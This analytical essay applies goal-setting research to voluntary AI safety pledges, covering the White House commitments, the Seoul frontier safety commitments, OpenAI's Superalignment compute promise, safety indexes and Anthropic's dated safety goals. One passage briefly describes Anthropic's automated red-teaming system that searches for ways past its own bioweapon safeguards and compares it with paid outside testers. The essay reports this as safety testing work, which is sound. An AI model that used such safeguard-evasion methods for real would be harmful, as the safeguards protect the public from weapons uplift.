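The Responsibility Deal kept numerical targets for salt when it took over salt reduction in 2011, so comparing the two schemes doesn't test specific targets against vague ones. Progress still slowed. According to a 2019 study by Laverty and colleagues, men's daily intake had been falling by about 0.20 grams a year before the change and fell by about 0.11 grams a year afterward. For women, the annual fall slowed from about 0.12 to 0.07 grams. Weaker oversight may be to blame, since companies now had more influence over the scheme and less reason to fear regulation. Manufacturers may also have made the easiest changes first.

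### Keeping a target in place

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the goal and measures performance against it at the end. An organization can drop its target, replace it or stop reporting on it, as Finnair did. Cui and colleagues note that some governments also replace a road safety target before it expires, after which the study scores those governments against the new one. A country that is about to miss a target can therefore avoid a recorded failure by setting another.

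Laboratory studies of commitment can't tell us much about targets set by firms and governments, because participants rarely have the power to cancel the experiment. Many English ambulance services missed their target until managers' jobs depended on it. Evidence from companies and countries suggests that exact targets often go with better results, including perhaps 10% fewer road deaths, but usually where somebody has also funded the work, done it and kept track of the results.

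## What the findings predict for AI safety pledges that set no targets

Goal-setting research suggests five predictions about a promise like the seventh White House commitment, in which companies agreed in general terms to advance AI safety research. Signatories will do very different amounts of work, and all of them will be able to say they complied. On average they will do less than if they had accepted a difficult target. Neither they nor the public will be able to tell whether progress is on course. Goals with dates and numbers, such as product releases and revenue, will draw attention away from the promise. Companies will have little reason to falsify figures but plenty of freedom over what to report.

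These are predictions only in a loose sense, because most of the evidence already existed when they were made. It is easy to find a theory that fits past events, but some of the evidence doesn't fit.

Most of the evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored the 16 signatories on 30 questions about the White House commitments. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that did excellent safety work but published nothing about it would have scored zero.

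### Different amounts of work, all of it compliant

Vague goals should produce results that vary widely, and companies also differ in size and business. The seventh commitment sets no amount, so no company can fall short of it.

Overall scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Twelve of the 16 companies, including Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, earned the point for advancing AI safety research. The scoring did not distinguish companies that did more of this research from those that did less. Apple and Anthropic both scored 50% on the seventh commitment as a whole.

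The scores are good evidence that companies doing different amounts can all claim to comply, but they don't show how much those amounts differed. Scores varied less on the seventh commitment, where they ranged from 25% to 100%, than on more concrete ones such as testing models for weaknesses, where they ranged from 0% to 100%. The theory predicts the opposite, but the scoring may explain this result. On the vaguest questions, Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the aim. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

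The overall spread probably has more to do with the companies than with the wording. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, although both groups made essentially the same promises. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

### Less effort than a hard target would have drawn

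The prediction about effort depends on more assumptions than the others. People trying to do their best tend to stop when they are satisfied, and a hard goal raises the level of performance that satisfies them. For this to affect a company's effort, the people who control its staff and computing power must accept the goal, and the work must be familiar enough that trying harder helps.

The prediction is about what companies would have done with a different promise, but no comparable group signed one with numerical targets. A small effect would also be very hard to detect. In the randomized trials that Epton and colleagues pooled, difficult goals had an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which is probably somewhat too high. The standard deviation of the 16 companies' scores was 19.5 percentage points, so an effect of that size would be worth about 9 points. The gap between the July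 and September signatories was 24 points, though their promises were equally specific.

On the seventh commitment, only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. To earn it, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection included the team's assessments in their pre-launch process and let the team use a full range of tools to block malicious users.

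The other 14 may have done more than is publicly known, because companies rarely publish a team's budget or powers. The gap between 2 companies on this question and 12 on safety research may also depend on how strict the scorers' test was for each.

### Concrete promises that scored badly

The averages don't show that companies did best on their most concrete promises, which we would expect if vagueness were the main reason they do too little.

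| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks (the seventh commitment) | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models for weaknesses | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report problems | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

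Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The commitment to protect them is fairly concrete. Companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, store the weights in a secure environment and set up a program to detect insider threats. This commitment still had the lowest average of the eight.

Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets full marks for weight security in their detailed results but is listed elsewhere among the companies that scored zero. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%, and counting it as 100% gives 22.9%. The average is the lowest either way.

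This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks. A company might reasonably keep quiet about how it protects its weights, because details could help a thief. And some signatories develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

The low score for rewarding outsiders is harder to attribute to companies not disclosing what they did. Companies agreed to set up contests or bounties for people who find weaknesses in their AI systems, and a bounty works only if people know about it. Any company that had one therefore had good reason to publicize it, yet eight of the 16 scored zero.

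The highest average score, for marking audio and visual content, also needs correcting because most companies that made no audio or visual models got full credit. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

A bounty program is a specific goal, but an easy one for a large technology company. Goal-setting theory predicts little extra effort from easy goals, and very little from any goal that people haven't accepted. The low scores on concrete promises are therefore consistent with the theory, but they count against the simpler idea that companies will keep a promise if it is clear enough.

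### No way to tell whether the work is on course

An open-ended pledge gives people nothing to compare their results with, so neither those doing the work nor anyone else can tell whether the work is behind.

Wang and colleagues had trouble judging progress even after turning the commitments into yes-or-no questions. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. For comparison, two people who gave points at random to about half the companies would agree roughly half the time. Ambiguous wording was a core source of the disagreements, along with the varying detail in companies' documents.

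An accord on AI-generated deception in elections had the same problem. Twenty-seven technology companies signed it in February 2024, and it contained eight commitments. A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, examined what the companies had done. They had no agreed measures of progress, so their reports varied widely and often left out what an outsider would need to judge them. X, for example, wrote that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". The Brennan Center accepted companies' claims without checking them, and often could not have checked them.

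People inside a company know more than this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes ways to measure, among other things, how the company divides its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

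That is more precise than anything in the White House commitments, and it would let people see whether the share rises or falls. But nobody can say whether 6% is on course without knowing the company's target. In the experiments on saving electricity and on strenuous exercise, feedback did little for people who had no demanding goal.

### Competition from goals with dates and numbers

A specific goal directs people towards the work it names, so an open-ended pledge should get less effort when the same people also have release dates and revenue targets. Companies rarely publish those internal targets, so the evidence is indirect.

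In the sixth White House commitment, on public reports, the companies agreed to describe both what their models could do and the safety evaluations they had conducted. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 had reported on capabilities, but only five had reported on safety evaluations. The wording was about equally clear for both, so the most likely reason for the difference is that describing capabilities helps sell the product.

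More direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In July 2023, it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) reported that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

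OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, but its promise to the Superalignment team ran for four years. A product team could therefore ask for chips for a launch a few weeks away, while Superalignment's deadline always left time to catch up. Research on distant goals would predict roughly this.

Office politics may explain as much of the team's trouble getting chips as competing goals do. Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman was rehired. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble worsened after that dispute, and that the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble had been there from the beginning, which would fit competing goals better.

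### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI promised Superalignment "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This promise is a useful comparison because it set both an amount and a time period.

That was still not specific enough to work as a goal. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, a team that was on schedule after one year could have received 20 units, 5 units or 1 unit. The team had no interim target to show which amount was right.

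About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. The New Yorker later put its share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the most generous reading that share could still have been on schedule, but few people would find this defense convincing, since the team that was supposed to use the rest no longer existed.

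Altman later reaffirmed a promise of at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. "Safety measures" covers much more than research on controlling superhuman AI, so a company could keep this promise while devoting almost none of those resources to that research, the original purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure is the added cost of monitoring and need not be related to the share of computing that goes to research.

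The number doesn't seem to have brought the team much computing power, but it made the shortfall visible. Journalists could ask whether the team had received 20%, sources could answer, and Altman had reason to repeat the promise in public. Over the same period, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for advancing AI safety research, counting anything the company had published up to the end of 2024. An outsider relying on that open-ended pledge would have seen no sign of a problem.

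### Less to falsify, more to leave out

A company with an open-ended pledge is like the students told to do their best in the word-puzzle experiment. It has no target to miss, so it has no motive to alter its figures.

The disputes over the White House commitments fit this. Eight companies published accounts of how they were meeting their promises, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of those accounts. Meta claimed credit for sharing information on risks because it had published material about its models, but the scorers wanted information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for a program that rewards people who find security flaws, without saying whether it covered the company's AI systems. Both disputes were about what should count, and nobody accused either company of inventing a number.

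The election accord also left signatories free to choose what to report. They had three opportunities to report, and on average they covered only 66.4% of the eight commitments, according to the Brennan Center. Google, one of the most thorough, reported a contribution of €25 million to a fact-checking fund. A company can publish an exact figure when it is flattering and a general statement otherwise, without saying anything false.

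This kind of selective reporting is probably less harmful than false reporting, because nobody relies on a made-up number. But it may be harder to notice. A spike in ambulance times at exactly eight minutes gave inspectors something to investigate, but a paragraph missing from a progress report looks much like an editing choice.

The research also suggests that when the work is exploratory, a hard target for results might do no better than an open-ended pledge. OpenAI's promise is not a test of this, because it was for computing power rather than discoveries, and the team apparently never got the computing power.

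### A promise with a date

A fairer test is a promise that sixteen companies made to the UK and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened on February 10, 2025. The document also contains open-ended promises, such as to "continually invest" in managing risks and to assign "sufficient resources" to the work.

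The deadline made it quick to check who had kept the promise. Nine days after it passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, breaks down the same results into six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short. By contrast, the first comprehensive scoring of the White House commitments came out about two years after the first companies signed.

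The deadline's effect on effort is less clear. Only 6 of 16 companies fully kept the dated promise, while 12 got credit for the vague one about safety research, but that is because almost anything counted as advancing research. Some companies had also published a framework before they promised to. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI released three days before the summit, dates the company's framework to December 2023, so the Seoul promise can't have caused it.

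Missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences. Four more companies signed later, making twenty, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still published nothing. These included all three Chinese signatories.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks that did exist on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and many described danger thresholds with unmeasurable words like "severe". Stelling and colleagues concluded that this made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

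Aviation has had decades to develop its safety rules, so a low score against that standard may not mean much. Comparing AI companies with each other is more informative. A company that adopted the AI industry's best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Goal-setting research offers a plausible explanation. The companies had a specific goal, to publish a document by a set date, and most of those that pursued it succeeded. How demanding the document should be was mostly up to them, so on that point they effectively had a "do your best" goal. But publishing a document is also much easier than binding the company to stop work on a profitable model, and that difference alone might explain what the companies did.

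### What has happened since

In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Three companies failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four did worse, one did better and three stayed the same.

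Every company did badly on "existential safety", which covers how a company would keep control of extremely capable systems. The best grade was C- according to the key findings, but the Future of Life Institute's own table of grades has none above D+.

The reviewers applied their own standards of good practice when grading companies, so the index doesn't measure whether any company kept a particular pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. Mistral, one of the companies that failed, told Axios that the index penalizes developers who release their models openly.

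The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. These were among the more specific promises in AI safety, though the thresholds were often vague. The retreat weakens the case that specific pledges produce more safety work. A promise to stop under certain conditions can become expensive to keep, which gives a company a reason to withdraw it. A promise to advance safety research creates no such pressure, so it can stay in place for years without changing what the company does.

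### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic argued some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. The new policy also introduced a public list of safety goals, most with target dates, which GovAI describes as non-binding.

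Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives reasons for its goals that are close to goal-setting theory. Many of the goals require different departments to work together, and Anthropic hopes that stating them clearly and publicly will act as a "forcing function". All full-time employees can read an unredacted version, so the people doing the work can at least see what the goals are.

Anthropic also records in *Previous goals* what happened to each goal from February 2026 that it has since completed or dropped.

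| Goal | Target date | Outcome reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two started by April 2 |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Finished by July 8 |
| Check systematically that its Claude models' training and behavior fit the company's principles for them | October 1, 2026 | Partly done, then retired October 19 |
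| Find ways past its own safeguards as well as outside testers can | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

Outsiders can learn a lot from this that they could never learn from the seventh White House commitment. For example, Anthropic moved a follow-up deadline for the first phase of a security project from May 15, 2026 to September 30 so that staff could work on a different security goal. Specific safety goals can evidently compete with each other as well as with product launches.

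Most of the goals were probably not hard in Locke's sense, which is that no more than one person in ten should reach them. When Anthropic set the goals for the data report and for choosing security projects, it wrote that it was highly confident of completing them. Such goals probably drew little extra effort, although they may still have helped people coordinate.

The goal of matching outside testers was more demanding, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in reaching it. The company pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping to make weapons. It built an automated system to do the same job and compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards against biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 cases, taking a day or two for each instead of weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged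 the test itself, and progress in AI may have made the goal easier after February. Still, the goal had a measurable result and a real chance of failure, as the research supports, and the company reached it almost three months early.

The goal on Claude's principles went less well. Anthropic tested its arguments that its models are well behaved less thoroughly than it had planned. It also stopped routinely running one check on its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considers "which goals are most effective for alignment", the work of making models behave as intended. No alignment goal with a target date has replaced it.

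The retirement of this goal does not confirm that dated targets suit exploratory research badly. The goal consisted mostly of procedures, such as running an audit before each major release, and Anthropic did not describe it as harmful to research. Anthropic kept the promise to publish updates to Claude's principles within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. That is routine work, for which the research suggests an exact target is most likely to help.

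Anthropic sometimes prefers to have no public target. After finishing the data report, it decided not to set a new dated goal for the next project because it thought other internal processes would move the work along well enough. If so, its staff may perform as well as they would with a public goal, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word.

### Are these pledges goals at all?

All of these predictions depend on people trying to achieve what a pledge says. A skeptic would object that companies sign pledges for good publicity and nobody inside has to treat them as goals, so experiments on people pursuing goals are irrelevant. The Brennan Center asked from the start whether the election accord was more than "PR window-dressing". The accord's signatories received favorable attention for signing, and fewer than half of them later provided a progress report for its own website.

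This objection is right about one of the predictions. Goals work only on people who accept them, so vague wording can't reduce the effort of people who weren't trying to keep a pledge, and a precise target wouldn't increase it. OpenAI's 20% pledge fits this view, and so do the ambulance services that mostly missed an exact target until managers' jobs depended on meeting it.

Other predictions hold whether or not a company was sincere when it made its pledge. If a pledge sets no amount, every signatory can claim to have kept it, nobody can measure progress against it, and each company can choose what to report. The prediction about competing goals also gives the same result, because a company that never meant to keep its pledge will still pursue its release dates and revenue, though without any conflict between them and the pledge.

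The objection also assumes that a company has a single attitude to its pledge. The Superalignment researchers evidently treated the 20% as a goal, since they kept asking for the chips, but executives turned down their requests. A pledge can therefore be a real goal for the people doing the work but carry little weight with those who control the resources. The experiments on commitment mostly studied people who could act on their goals themselves, so they offer limited guidance on such cases.

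The scores from Wang and colleagues can't show how much of the pledging was publicity. If the July 2023 signatories scored higher because their practices already fitted the commitments, signing may have changed very little, even at companies that were sincere. To find out whether signing changed anything, researchers would need to compare companies' budgets, staff and plans before and after they signed, but the scorers had only the documents that companies had chosen to publish.
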